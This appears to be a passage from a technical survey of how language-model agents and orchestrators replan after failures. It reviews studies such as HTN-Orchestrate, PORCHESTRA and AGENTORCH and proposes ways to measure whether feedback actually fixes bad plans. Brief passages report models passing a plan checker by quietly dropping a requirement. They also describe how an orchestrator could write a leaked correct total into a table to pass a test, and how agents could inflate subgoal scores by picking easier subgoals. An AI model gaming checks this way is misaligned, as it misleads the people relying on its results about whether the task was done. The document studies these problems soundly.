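An agent that avoids the failed action still has to find one that works. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 830 database questions and a library of 4,450 functions. Each question had at least two solutions that used different functions. In the harder version, the benchmark disabled the function that the agent first tried to use for a solution, reported that it was unavailable and suggested trying another. The question always remained solvable.

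| Model | Accuracy with all functions working | Accuracy after a function failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

Finding a replacement for the disabled function was evidently a large part of the difficulty. The error message was clear and correct but didn't include the alternative, so the agents had to search the library for it. In 53% to 66% of failed runs, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in their search results. When Qwen2.5 had only three functions to choose from and could see them all, a disabled function lowered its accuracy only slightly.

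When the researchers left the models only functions that could not answer the question, Llama 3.3 was more likely to stop early, while Qwen2.5 generally kept trying. Wang and colleagues did not fully test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting, so current agents may recover more often.

An HTN planner has an advantage here because its methods already list alternatives, such as region C's second archive. An orchestrator can give a subagent the same advantage by listing alternatives in the subagent's prompt.

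### What a retry should add

As a rule, a retry needs new information. If neither the context nor the world has changed, a model that always chooses the most likely next token will do the same thing again. A model with some randomness may do something different, which can be enough if the first failure was bad luck and a test can detect success. Randomness is much less likely to help if the agent lacks a fact, such as the date format an archive accepts.

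New information can come from an error message, a test result, a page of documentation, another agent or a change in the world. For example, an archive that timed out at 10:05 may open at 11:00, so it can be reasonable to wait and send the same request again. A model's second opinion adds less, unless the model has checked something specific.

For region C, a useful retry prompt might be: "The main archive timed out at 10:05 and 10:20. Use the second archive, which holds the same audited accounts." This keeps the finding, leaves out the text of the failed call and gives the subagent something different to do. If the orchestrator has nothing new to add, it should gather more evidence or report the failure before it retries.

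The information also has to reach an agent that can use it. If the sales total is wrong because the orchestrator added the figures before converting them, the orchestrator has to reflect on its own plan. Asking each regional subagent to reflect and try again will only bring back the same correct figures.

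## Revising an orchestrator's plan from subagent reports

If the fault lies in the orchestrator's own plan, the orchestrator has to revise it using what its subagents have reported so far. Systems that do this differ mainly in what triggers the revision, which can be a failed subtask, a lack of progress, the end of each step, or a request from a subagent that is still working.

### Three early designs

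*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller et al., 2023) splits a task only after an executor has failed at it. The executor, a language model, attempts the whole task and ends by writing "task completed" or "task failed". If it fails, a planner breaks the task into a few subtasks and marks whether all of them must succeed or any one is enough. For example, it might split finding a mug into looking on the countertop and, if that fails, looking in the cabinet. Each subtask goes through the same procedure, down to a fixed depth.

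With GPT-3.5 as both planner and executor, ADaPT completed 71.6% of ALFWorld's household tasks. An executor that retried the whole task completed 47.8%, and a system that planned once and never revised the plan completed 43.3%. ADaPT used about as many model calls as the retrying executor, so extra attempts don't explain its advantage. ADaPT also completed more tasks when it could split them into more levels of subtasks. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, which may not need to split tasks this finely.

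In *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), the orchestrator changes the plan when progress stalls. It keeps a task ledger of the plan, the known facts, the facts still to find and some educated guesses. It also keeps a progress ledger, for which it answers five questions before each assignment: whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether the team is making progress, which agent should act next, and what that agent should do.

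A counter goes up whenever the team gets stuck in a loop or stops making progress. Once the counter passes two, the orchestrator considers what may have gone wrong, updates the task ledger, revises the plan and clears the other agents' contexts. This threshold means the team can recover from a small setback without a new plan.

Fourney and colleagues replaced this orchestrator with one that only chose which agent should act next. Performance fell by 31% on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and code. The simpler orchestrator also had no initial plan and gave the agents no explicit instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how much replanning contributed.

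Xu, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMAS*, tested record-keeping more directly. They kept the same agents in the same order and compared runs with and without a record of the plan, the results and an evaluator's verdict on each stage. The agents succeeded more often with the record. The evidence is thin, though, because the scores in the paper's main results are consistent with test sets of only about ten questions each.

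In *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the planner writes a new plan after every action. In one example, the user asks the agent to follow the top contributor to a software project. The first plan can only include a step to identify that person. Once the executor has opened the list of contributors, the planner can put the person's name in the next plan, so the plan also works as a memory.

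On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites, revising the plan raised success from 43.6% to 53.9%. With an executor that had no special training, success rose from 29.6% to 44.2%. The researchers had also trained the planner on examples of replanning, so some of the gain may come from that training. They acknowledge that replanning after every action is slow and suggest that the executor could decide when a new plan is needed.

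### Waiting for results before planning the next part

HTN-Orchestrate, which Deng and colleagues published in October 2026, delays some planning decisions until the relevant results arrive. It represents the plan as a graph with two kinds of link. Hierarchy links connect each task to its subtasks, as in a decomposition tree. Dependency links connect each subtask to any sibling whose result it needs.

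Let Ch(v) be the subtasks of v, and Pred(v) the subtasks whose results v needs. The planner can act on v when v is ready, which requires three things:

- Ch(v) is empty, meaning the planner has not yet split v.
- v is still pending.
- Every subtask in Pred(v) has completed.

The planner then either splits v or sends it to a local orchestrator. The planner already has the results that v depends on, so it doesn't have to predict them when deciding how to split v.

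Suppose that in the sales plan, "convert the figures into euros" depends on the three regional subtasks. The planner waits for the figures before splitting the conversion into subtasks. Region A's figures turn out to be in euros already, so the planner creates conversion subtasks only for regions B and C.

The ready condition can enforce only the dependencies the planner has recorded. If the planner does not record that the total depends on the converted figures, the addition can start as soon as the regional figures arrive, and the total will again be meaningless. The system's check for cycles cannot detect this error, because omitting a dependency does not create a cycle.

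One of the paper's cases shows the benefit of waiting for one subtask's results before planning the next. The question asks when a radio station began broadcasting, and the clues involve a 1993 supplement to a role-playing game, a children's book that one of the supplement's authors published in 2015, and that author's father. HTN-Orchestrate first found the supplement and its four authors, and only then planned the next subtask, which was to check which of the four had written a children's book.

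A version that had to write its whole plan in advance could not name the authors, so it planned a separate search for children's authors who had worked on role-playing games, and then a subtask to compare the two lists. Both versions answered correctly, but the one that waited launched 15 workers and the other launched 20.

Each local orchestrator receives the original request along with its own subtask, so it would still have a word like "audited" even if the subtask left it out. It can send out workers, wait for their reports or finish. Some workers do research, while others check a proposed answer. If a report exposes a gap, the local orchestrator can start another search within the same subtask without changing the higher-level plan.

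Results then travel up the hierarchy. If yᵥ is the result of task v, and Cᵥ is the background that v's local orchestrator receives, then

yᵥ = Orchestrate(v, Cᵥ) if v has no subtasks

yᵥ = Synthesize(v, the results of all tasks in Ch(v)) otherwise

A model writes each synthesis and can leave out a caveat from a worker's report. To prevent this, the prompts reserve the label "resolved" for results whose decisive claim has positive support.

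### Rebuilding the plan from the original task

Sometimes the results show that no part of the current plan is likely to lead to an answer, or a subtask fails outright. HTN-Orchestrate can then rebuild:

1. It finishes or stops the work in progress.
2. It extracts supported facts from the workers' reports, including partial ones. Each fact needs a word-for-word supporting quotation and a reference to its source.
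3. It discards the old graph and starts a new one from the original task.
4. The planner receives the supported facts, the questions that remain open and the reason the previous approach stopped. Its instructions are to identify the open question that would best narrow the search, and to leave room for a candidate that nobody has considered yet.

When the orchestrator goes back to the original task and writes a new plan, it is replanning rather than repairing the old one. This keeps errors in the old subtasks' wording from carrying over automatically. The orchestrator uses facts from the workers' reports to write the new plan but does not mark any part of it as done. A quotation from a source shows that a worker had some basis for a claim, although the source may be wrong.

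In one of the paper's cases, the task is to identify the third song in a 24-song list that a music blog published on 27 December. The clues are a weekly feature on the blog and the album that contains the list's 21st song. Under the first plan, a subtask ran out of time before the post was found.

HTN-Orchestrate kept its record of candidate albums, weekly features and posts it had ruled out. The new plan added a search based on the weekly feature and a separate subtask to match albums with lists. The renewed search found the post and confirmed its list of songs. Another timeout then ended the run, but the system had enough evidence to give the right answer, "Serial Killer" by Tobin Sprout. A version that could not rebuild its plan incorrectly answered "Silent Night".

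The successful run used 72 workers and the unsuccessful one used 18, so the extra searching may have mattered as much as the new plan. It is also unclear whether the first plan was badly formed, since it included a search for the post that might have succeeded with more time.

### How much rebuilding adds

Deng and colleagues removed one feature at a time and tested each version on the same 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. Every version used the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the system could rebuild at most once per question.

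| Version | Correct | Accuracy | Workers per question | Median time | Questions with a rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 184 | 92.0% | 23.2 | 25 minutes | 35 |
| Plan written in advance | 181 | 90.5% | 24.8 | 30 minutes | 45 |
| One worker per subtask | 179 | 89.5% | 6.1 | 18 minutes | 64 |
| No rebuilding | 179 | 89.5% | 19.0 | 28 minutes | 0 |

The full system rebuilt its plan on 35 questions and answered 27 of them correctly. The version without rebuilding got only five fewer right, so we can't assume that all 27 correct answers were due to rebuilding.

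Both versions answered the same 175 questions correctly and the same 12 incorrectly. Only the full system was right on nine others, and only the version without rebuilding was right on another four, which gives the net difference of five. Because the version without rebuilding missed only nine questions that the full system got right, it must have answered at least 18 of the 27 "rescued" questions correctly.

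A system that cannot rebuild its plan may still answer correctly, because it has to give an answer and the evidence it has gathered may be enough. Its first plan may also have been better by luck, since the versions with and without rebuilding planned each question separately. The number of recovered runs therefore overstates the benefit of rebuilding.

The full system rebuilds its plan mainly on questions that are already going badly. Its accuracy was 77% on questions where it rebuilt and 95% on the others, but because of this selection, the gap doesn't show that rebuilding does harm.

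Even the net gain of five is uncertain. The researchers ran each version once per question, and the model's output is partly random, so a second run of the same version would probably give different answers to some questions. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 13 questions on which their results differed would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur about 27% of the time.

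The evidence for waiting to plan a dependent subtask until its prerequisites have returned is weaker still. Only the full system was right on eight questions, and only the version that planned in advance was right on five. A gap at least this large would occur by chance more than half the time. The full system waited in this way on only 57 of the 200 questions, so the sample may be too small to reveal a real benefit. The full system did take less time and use slightly fewer workers.

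With one worker per subtask, the system rebuilt its plan on almost twice as many questions as the full version did, apparently because the workers' results were poorer. But it took about half as long on average and lost only 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, so it could be the better choice when time or money is short.

A cleaner test of rebuilding would copy each run at the moment the planner decides to rebuild. One copy would answer immediately, another would continue with the old plan, and a third would rebuild. Giving the second and third copies the same budget would separate the value of a new plan from the value of more searching.

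HTN-Orchestrate as a whole also did better than Agent Team, in which a main agent sends out subagents in parallel without an explicit hierarchy. On all 1,266 BrowseComp questions, HTN-Orchestrate scored 89.7% and Agent Team scored 87.3%. On PRL-Bench, a set of research problems in physics, HTN-Orchestrate met 46.0% of the marking criteria on average and Agent Team met 35.8%. Deng and colleagues did not test HTN-Orchestrate on PRL-Bench with individual features removed, so the source of that larger gain is unknown.

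### Being told to replan and being told why

When an orchestrator replans after a report, it gets both another attempt and new information. An experiment on cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by computers) comes close to separating their effects.

In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models plan missions for trucks, drones, robot arms and other machines. Each model turned a request into a tree of subtasks, some in sequence and some in parallel, and wrote a set of formal rules about order, timing and safety. A program checked the plan and the rules for contradictions. A control-synthesis tool then searched for movements that the simulated machines could make while following the plan and obeying the rules.

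If the tool failed, it sent the model that had written the plan a diagnosis identifying the subtasks involved and the problem, such as a broken rule or a robot arm assigned two jobs at once. No outside event disrupted these plans, so a failure usually meant that the plan or its rules had been wrong from the start.

In one example, two trucks travelling at one metre per second must cross a site in parallel within 20 seconds while staying at least a metre apart. A robot arm must then unload them. The first plan started the unloading at the same time as the driving, and the checker caught this contradiction before the tool ran.

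With the order corrected, the tool found that the trucks' direct routes crossed at a point they would reach at the same moment. It reported the broken safety rule and the two driving subtasks involved. The model sent one truck on a detour of about 37 metres, which avoided the collision but missed the deadline. After a second report, the model gave each truck a 20-metre route along the edges of the site. The routes shared one stretch of road, but the trucks used it at different times. The final plan met every requirement in the original request.

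To measure what the diagnoses contributed, the researchers compared the full system with two others. One could not replan after the tool failed, and the other could replan but received only a notice that an error had occurred. They used seven scenes with four missions each and ran every mission five times, for 140 runs per combination of model and feedback.

| Model | No replanning | Told only that an error occurred | Full feedback |
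|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.1% | 65.0% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 63.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 50.0% | 58.6% | 81.4% |

On average across the three models, the bare notice, which gave the orchestrator a chance to replan, raised success by about 14 percentage points, and the details added another 19 or 20. For GPT-5, the notice added 9 points and the details 24 more, while for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the notice added 23 points and the details 11 more.

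Detailed feedback helped most when the model could not easily guess the fault. On the scene with the trucks and the robot arm, Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded in 95% of runs with full feedback and in none with the bare notice. On the two household scenes, where agents performed actions such as switching off a light, it succeeded at least as often with the bare notice as with full feedback.

The separation is not perfect. The bare notice seems to have replaced the checker's reports as well as the tool's, but the version that could not replan still received detailed reports from the checker. If so, the 14 points understate the value of another attempt, and some of the 19 or 20 points come from the checker's help.

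Dai and colleagues used scripts and manual inspection to judge success against the original request. This matters because a model can pass the tool's checks by dropping a requirement. After a collision report, for example, a model sometimes sent the trucks one after the other although the request specified "in parallel". The researchers counted such runs as failures.

This is good evidence that a specific report can help a model correct a plan that was wrong from the start. The reports were unusually reliable, though, because they came from a program that had the formal rules and could identify which one failed. A subagent reporting in prose may be vaguer or less honest. The models also corrected their plans before executing them, so they never had to undo the effects of a bad plan.

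### Reports from subagents that are still working

An orchestrator may learn about a problem too late if subagents report only when they finish. In *AOrchestra*, for instance, a subagent with the wrong tools has to give up or run out of steps before the orchestrator can create a better-equipped one, and the replacement starts without the first one's working history.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PORCHESTRA, a system in which subagents can pause and ask the orchestrator for changes. Each request must include the current status, the requested change and evidence from the subagent's tools. The orchestrator can change the subagent's goal, background information, tools or number of steps, or stop it altogether. If the orchestrator makes a change, the same subagent continues from where it paused, with its history intact.

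One question in their tests asked for the 2020 population of the island that the longest-lived vertebrate is named after, according to Wikipedia as of 1 January 2021. The subagent identified the Greenland shark, but its search tools returned only later population figures, so it asked for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator gave it a tool for running code and an example of how to query Wikipedia's revision history. With its next action, the subagent found 56,081, which it rounded to 56,000 as the question required.

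Here the orchestrator's plan named the right subtask but supplied the wrong tools, and the subagent's report was enough to correct the tools. The request came late, however, after the subagent had already made 26 searches and page requests. The method depends on a subagent recognising that it is stuck.

The same study also compared requests from subagents with other ways of prompting a change. One test removed a tool at a random moment. Subagents that could ask for help recovered in 92% of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. When the orchestrator instead checked in every 5, 10 or 20 steps, more frequent checks made recovery faster and more reliable but cost more. On GAIA2, a benchmark of assistant tasks where circumstances can change midway, frequent checks helped with changing requirements but could interrupt useful work and lower overall success. An orchestrator that acted only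 when a subagent finished or hit an error often missed problems that produced no error message.

With Gemini 3 Flash as the orchestrator and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the subagents, PORCHESTRA completed 55.5% of GAIA2 tasks and *AOrchestra* completed 43.0%. On the tasks that specifically tested adaptation to change, they completed 46.9% and 24.1%. The gap was much smaller on GAIA, where they completed 77.6% and 75.2%. Early reports thus seem most useful when the situation can change during a subtask.

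Feng and colleagues then tested the system on GAIA2 with parts removed. Preventing the orchestrator from changing a subagent's goal lowered success by 10.2 percentage points, more than preventing changes to background information (7.8), tools (7.1) or the number of steps (6.3). Evidence was the most valuable of the three parts of a request. Without it, the orchestrator had difficulty judging whether a subagent's account was reliable and whether the requested change was justified.

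Even with pauses to communicate, PORCHESTRA cost about 11% less per task than *AOrchestra* on GAIA and 40% less on GAIA2 when the subagents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2. Most of the saving came from the subagents, which spent less effort on work that could not succeed.

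## Testing whether execution feedback fixed a bad plan

Agents generally succeed more often when they can revise their plans after seeing what happened, but success can rise for reasons other than feedback fixing a bad plan. The best-controlled evidence suggests that agents can use execution reports to fix plans that were wrong from the start. However, most of the measured improvement comes from correcting mistakes that a program could have found without running the plan.

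### Why success can rise without a better plan

An agent that gets more attempts can succeed more often even if it learns nothing from its failures. If it succeeds on 40% of independent attempts, it will succeed at least once in three attempts 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the time. Extra attempts help only if something recognises a success and stops there, as a test does in many experiments. Extra searching also made the results for HTN-Orchestrate harder to interpret, where a version that could not rebuild its plan still answered most of the "rescued" questions.

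The control runs should have the same number of attempts and the same budget as the runs with feedback, but no feedback. In Dai and colleagues' study of trucks and robot arms, a notice that an error had occurred, with no details, served nearly the same purpose. The control runs should start with a clean context, because a model that can see its failed action tends to repeat it, which would make the feedback look more effective than it is.

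Feedback can also reveal the correct answer. For example, if the sales plan adds the regional figures before converting them, the test feedback might include the correct total, about 80 million euros. The orchestrator could then write that number in the table and pass the test without fixing the plan, which would fail again on next year's accounts. To rule this out, researchers can withhold scores and correct answers, then run the revised plan on cases that supplied no feedback, such as the 2024 accounts.

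Even telling an agent that it has not finished gives it information it may not have in practice. The household robots tested by Farag and colleagues in effect received this feedback. A fairer test lets the agent decide when to stop and counts stopping too early as a failure.

Sometimes the plan was sound and the executor made a mistake. If a subagent mistypes an archive's address and a second subagent gets it right under a new plan, the new plan may get credit it doesn't deserve. Researchers can check by rerunning the original plan several times with the same executor. If it sometimes works, it was not badly formed. They can also give both plans to an executor that follows instructions exactly.

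Finally, a run may reveal an error that was already visible in the plan. If the step that writes the sales table uses a figure that no earlier step produces, the run will fail, but an automatic checker could have found the gap by reading the plan. A control for this gives the model only the checker's messages and measures how much the plan improves. Finding these errors without a run also matters in practice, because a trial run can send messages or change records before it fails.

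Together, these comparisons can show where an improvement came from. Let S₀ be the success rate of the original plans. Let S_blind be the rate after the model rewrites them without feedback, S_check the rate after it sees only a checker's messages, and S_run the rate after it sees a full report of a run. With the same executor and the same unseen test cases throughout,

S_run − S₀ = (S_blind − S₀) + (S_check − S_blind) + (S_run − S_check)

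S_blind − S₀ is the value of another attempt, S_check − S_blind is the value of checking, and S_run − S_check is the value of running the plan.

### Revising 650 business procedures

In *AGENTORCH*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured all of these rates except S_blind. Their benchmark contains 650 standard operating procedures from Workato, whose software automates work across business applications. A procedure may, for example, require getting approval before making a payment or searching for duplicates before creating a record.

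A model receives a description of a procedure and a list of 64 tools for services such as Slack and Salesforce. It writes a complete workflow, with any branches and loops, before it sees the data. The workflow then runs as a program without calling the model again. The 3,220 variants, about five per procedure, change the inputs, lead the workflow down different branches or make a tool fail at a point where the procedure specifies what to do.

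This design removes executor errors, because the program does exactly what the workflow specifies. It also excludes events that the procedure did not provide for, so a workflow that fails was almost always wrong from the start. The workflows ran in a simulation of the business services, which appears to be accurate. When Liu and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the correct workflows in it, the runs scored 98.5%.

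Half of the accuracy score comes from five yes-or-no checks on how the workflow ran: whether it used the right tools, followed the right order, had no unexpected failures, used the right inputs and took the right branch. The other half depends on whether the workflow made all the required changes, with none duplicated or unintended. A workflow that reaches the right result by another route loses marks. Liu and colleagues defend this penalty by arguing that a business may need to prove it followed the procedure. They also report a stricter measure that ignores the route and requires both the changes and the final output to be correct.

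In the revision experiment, each of eight models wrote a workflow, received a report of how it ran and rewrote the whole workflow, repeating this for three rounds. The report covered the tool calls with their inputs and results or errors, the branches taken and the final output. It never included a score or the correct workflow.

Accuracy rose for all eight models, by 6.18 percentage points on average. In a second version of the experiment, Liu and colleagues showed the models reports from only two variants of each procedure and tested the revised workflows on the others. Accuracy on these unseen variants rose by 6.13 points. The table shows the results on the unseen variants before and after revision.

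| Model | Accuracy | Changes and output both correct | Runs with nothing to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29.1% → 40.1% | 14.4% → 22.2% | 45.2% → 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27.2% → 35.5% | 12.4% → 16.7% | 44.9% → 31.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 14.5% → 21.9% | 6.9% → 9.8% | 67.6% → 51.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 14.5% → 20.2% | 4.3% → 6.7% | 66.9% → 54.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.2% → 19.1% | 4.8% → 6.6% | 63.6% → 50.5% |
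| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 3.8% → 9.6% | 1.9% → 4.3% | 90.7% → 79.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.8% → 11.1% | 3.2% → 4.4% | 78.6% → 69.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.5% → 11.1% | 3.3% → 5.3% | 77.3% → 71.1% |

Across all eight models, revision raised the accuracy score in 2,214 unseen cases and lowered it in 165, so the models did not simply fit their workflows to the runs they had seen. But the revised workflows still performed poorly. On average, only 9.5% of runs ended with both the changes and the output correct, up from 6.4% before revision, and more than half still produced nothing to score.

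Reports from two variants also helped as much as reports from all of them. This makes sense if most faults prevented the workflow from running, since such a fault shows up in every variant.

### Faults of form and faults of strategy

A workflow has a fault of form if it can't run as written. It might omit an input that a tool requires, or refer to the result of a step that doesn't exist. A workflow with a fault of strategy runs without errors but does the wrong thing, like the sales plan that adds up amounts in three currencies. A plan with either fault is badly formed.

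Liu and colleagues traced the source of the improvement for three of the models. They separated workflows that had first failed an automatic check from those that could already run. They also ran a version in which the models saw only the checker's error messages and no report of a run. The table splits the total improvement in accuracy in these two ways, in percentage points.

| | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-4B | Average |
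|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain from revision | 7.61 | 3.41 | 4.88 | 5.30 |
| From making invalid workflows valid | 7.09 | 2.75 | 4.88 | 4.91 |
| From workflows that were already valid | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Gain from the checker's messages alone | 6.10 | 1.70 | 4.20 | 4.00 |
| Extra gain from running the workflow | 1.51 | 1.71 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

On average, making invalid workflows valid accounted for 4.91 points of the 5.30-point gain. The checker's messages alone produced 4.00 points, and running the workflow added the other 1.30. The balance differed between models, and for Qwen3-30B-A3B, running the workflow contributed as much as checking it.

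Across all eight models, revision turned 641 invalid workflows into valid ones. In 538 of these, the original workflow was readable but had errors in the tools' inputs or in references between steps. The other 103 had more basic problems, such as output that the program could not read as a workflow. The checks could detect the original errors in all 641 without running anything.

The 1.30 points don't measure how many strategy faults the models fixed. If the checker's messages improved only invalid workflows, about 0.9 of the 1.30 points came from workflows that were initially invalid. Some of these probably became runnable after one revision, and running them then exposed another fault, which could have been anything from a badly chosen input to a missing branch.

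The 0.39 points from workflows that were already valid are more informative, because those workflows had plenty left to fix. About 62% of Qwen3-4B's original runs produced nothing to score, and only 3.9% got both the changes and the output right, so roughly nine in ten scorable runs had a wrong or incomplete result. Yet showing Qwen3-4B reports of its valid workflows produced no measurable gain.

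The likely reason is that these reports contained facts but no assessment of them. If the orchestrator in the sales example reads that every archive opened, the addition returned 970 million and the table reached the finance team, it still has to infer that the total is meaningless. An error message, by contrast, indicates that something is wrong and often where to look.

Liu and colleagues did not include a group that rewrote its workflows without feedback. Some of the 4.00 points could therefore come from having another try, since a new draft may be valid by luck. This matters less for the 1.30 points, because the models in both versions could rewrite their workflows.

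The results might also differ for stronger models. Claude Opus 5 with reasoning enabled produced nothing to score in only 6.2% of runs, so it had few errors of form to fix. But the changes and output were both correct in just 32.3% of its runs. Most of its remaining mistakes must therefore be ones the checker does not detect, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the model could correct them from execution reports.

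Indirect evidence suggests that seeing results does help such a model. When Opus 5 chose one action at a time and saw each result before choosing the next, it got the changes and output right in 55.3% of runs. It also saw the actual inputs, but that probably explains little of the difference. In a separate test of six models that wrote the whole workflow in advance, seeing the inputs lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.18 points. Execution feedback may therefore be more useful for choosing the next step than for correcting a finished plan, but this comparison does not separate the effect of seeing results from the effect of deciding one step at a time.

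Errors in a plan's form can be fixed with fewer resources than trial runs require. Liu and colleagues had six models build their workflows piece by piece, with a checker accepting or rejecting each addition. This raised accuracy by 10 points on average, but the effect ranged from a gain of 24.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B to a loss of 6.9 points for Qwen3-4B. Training five models on 3,000 other procedures and their correct workflows raised accuracy by 12 points on average, and every model improved.

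The distinction between the two kinds of fault depends partly on the checker. In the study by Dai and colleagues, the collision between trucks was a fault of strategy, and a control tool found it by calculation before any machine moved. A checker with a record of each figure's currency could likewise reject the sales plan without running it. Neither tool could detect that an archive closed in 2024 unless somebody had recorded the closure. A trial run is most useful for finding facts like this, which are missing from both the plan and the checker.

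A direct test of strategy repair would start with workflows that pass every check and produce no errors but contain a known mistake, such as a conversion step in the wrong place. One group of models would rewrite each workflow without feedback, and another would rewrite it using a report of the run. Researchers would then compare the new workflows on fresh inputs. They should also include some correct workflows, because a model that changes every plan would fix some faults and introduce others.

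### Replanning on live websites

Plans for websites are harder to test because no checker can confirm in advance that a page will contain the expected button. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) studied replanning on 104 tasks on live sites, using small models from 2025. A model first wrote a list of subgoals in prose or in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation in which each action has preconditions and effects. An executor tried to achieve each subgoal, and GPT-5 nano judged whether it had succeeded. If a subgoal failed repeatedly, the model could write one new plan.

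With both kinds of plan, the agents completed a larger share of their subgoals and succeeded on more tasks after replanning. But the plans became less similar to plans based on human experts' annotations. The table shows this for GPT-5 nano. The first four rows cover the steps in the human plans, and the last covers the steps in the model's own plans.

| | Prose plans | PDDL plans |
|---|---|---|
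| Human steps matched one to one | 60.6% → 56.1% | 67.7% → 59.0% |
| Human steps partly covered | 5.7% → 6.1% | 7.4% → 6.9% |
| Human steps split into several | 29.5% → 33.8% | 22.7% → 19.6% |
| Human steps missing | 4.2% → 4.0% | 2.2% → 14.5% |
| Model's steps with no human counterpart | 29.4% → 35.0% | 15.4% → 15.4% |

The rise in missing steps in the PDDL plans, from 2.2% to 14.5%, could be harmless. Under the replanning instructions, the model had to decide whether the old plan was salvageable and, if so, list only the remaining steps. When such a plan is compared with the full human plan, the steps the model had already completed look missing.

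The model may also have dropped steps it still needed. In one of the study's tasks, the agent had to find the current deals at Great Escape, one of several parks run by Six Flags. Its plan was to open the deals section, select the park and extract the deals. The agent opened the menu of parks but repeatedly failed to select the right one. A new plan could safely omit opening the deals section if that page was already open, but if it omitted selecting the park, the agent might report deals for a different park.

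The measure can't distinguish these cases. The share of missing steps hardly changed in the prose plans, perhaps because the model more often started again from scratch when it wrote in prose. To distinguish the cases, researchers could add the agent's completed steps to the new plan, then compare the combined list with the human plan. Any step still missing would be one that the agent had dropped.

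Less agreement with the human plans doesn't necessarily mean the new plans were worse. A task can have several good plans, and an agent that has explored a website may have found an obstacle that the human plan doesn't account for. The subgoal completion rate is also ambiguous because each agent is measured against its own list, so it can improve its score by choosing easier subgoals or splitting one into smaller pieces. The increase in completed tasks is better evidence, since the original request stayed the same.

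Even that increase may not come from better plans. GPT-5 nano succeeded on only 36.4% of tasks when following the human plans, so many failures must have occurred during execution. About a third of its actions had no effect on the page, and 32% of the links it tried to visit directly did not exist. A second attempt could recover from some of these errors even with the old plan. Aghzal and colleagues did not rerun the old plan to check, so it is unclear how much the new plans contributed.

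A poor executor also gets limited benefit from a better plan. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on only 17.3% of tasks with the human plans, and 41.2% of its actions had no effect. The model gained very little from replanning.

The judge adds some uncertainty to all these success rates. People agreed with 41 of 50 sampled decisions about subgoals and 43 of 50 about whole tasks. If the judge tends to accept unfinished work, an agent that makes more attempts has more chances to be wrongly marked as successful.

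### Smaller gains as first plans improve

Replanning also adds less when the first attempt is more likely to succeed. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 34 simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer or stacking blocks. A planner generated eight images showing how the scene should look at successive moments, and a controller moved the arm to match each one. If the task was incomplete at the end of the plan, the planner made another from the current scene.

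The researchers then improved the system by retraining its planner and controller on its own successful runs. They compared the original system with the version produced by three rounds of this training.

| | Success without replanning | Success with replanning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 83.3% | 89.8% | 6.5 points |
| After three rounds of training | 92.1% | 95.2% | 3.1 points |

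Replanning removed about 39% of failures in both the original and the trained system. Its gain in percentage points was about half as large for the trained system because that system had fewer failures to rescue. Without replanning, it failed in 7.9% of runs, compared with 16.7% for the original.

A study that starts with a weak planner can find a large gain in success rate that would shrink with a stronger planner. This is a reason to also report the share of failures the agent recovers from. That share may change with a stronger planner too, since the remaining failures could be harder to fix, as Claude Opus 5's runs on Workato's procedures suggest.

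The robot experiment does not isolate plan quality, because the training also changed the controller. Grislain and colleagues found that the planner and controller had adapted to each other. The planner had learned to output target scenes that this controller could reach, so its plans might have failed with another. Replanning also gave the robot extra attempts, and the simulator ended each run at the first success.

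Later rounds of feedback can help less than the first. Across four feedback methods, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning*, found that the first round reversed 46% of the wrong directions planted in agents' plans, while the second and third reversed 13% and 7% of those that remained. Later rounds can still help, since accuracy on Workato's procedures generally kept rising over all three. But an average over several rounds can hide a large early improvement followed by very little, so researchers should report each round separately.

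## Telling a repair from a change of goal

A revised plan can also succeed more often because its goal is easier. For example, the sales table is much easier to produce if the orchestrator stops requiring audited accounts. Judging whether the goal has changed requires a definition of "the same goal", and planners use two that can give different answers.

### End states and tasks

A goal state is a list of facts that must hold when the agent finishes. For the sales request, the facts might be that a table shows 2025 sales for three regions in euros, with a total, and that the finance team has the table. A task network, the set of tasks an HTN planner starts from, also restricts how the agent reaches that state. In the formalism Höller and colleagues use, a problem can include both a goal state and a task network, and a plan must satisfy both.

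Their toll-road driver, who replanned after a road closure, reached the destination with one toll unpaid. The new plan achieves the end state but is not a way of doing the original task. The designer could try to add the toll rule to the goal state by requiring that the driver owe nothing at the end. The planner would then have to count stretches of road, and in STRIPS, a basic notation for planning problems, the designer would have to set a maximum number of stretches in advance.

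The finance team's word "audited" causes a similar problem. A table built from audited accounts can contain the same numbers as one built from drafts, so a goal state that describes only the table can't distinguish them. Somebody has to record the source of each figure as a separate fact.

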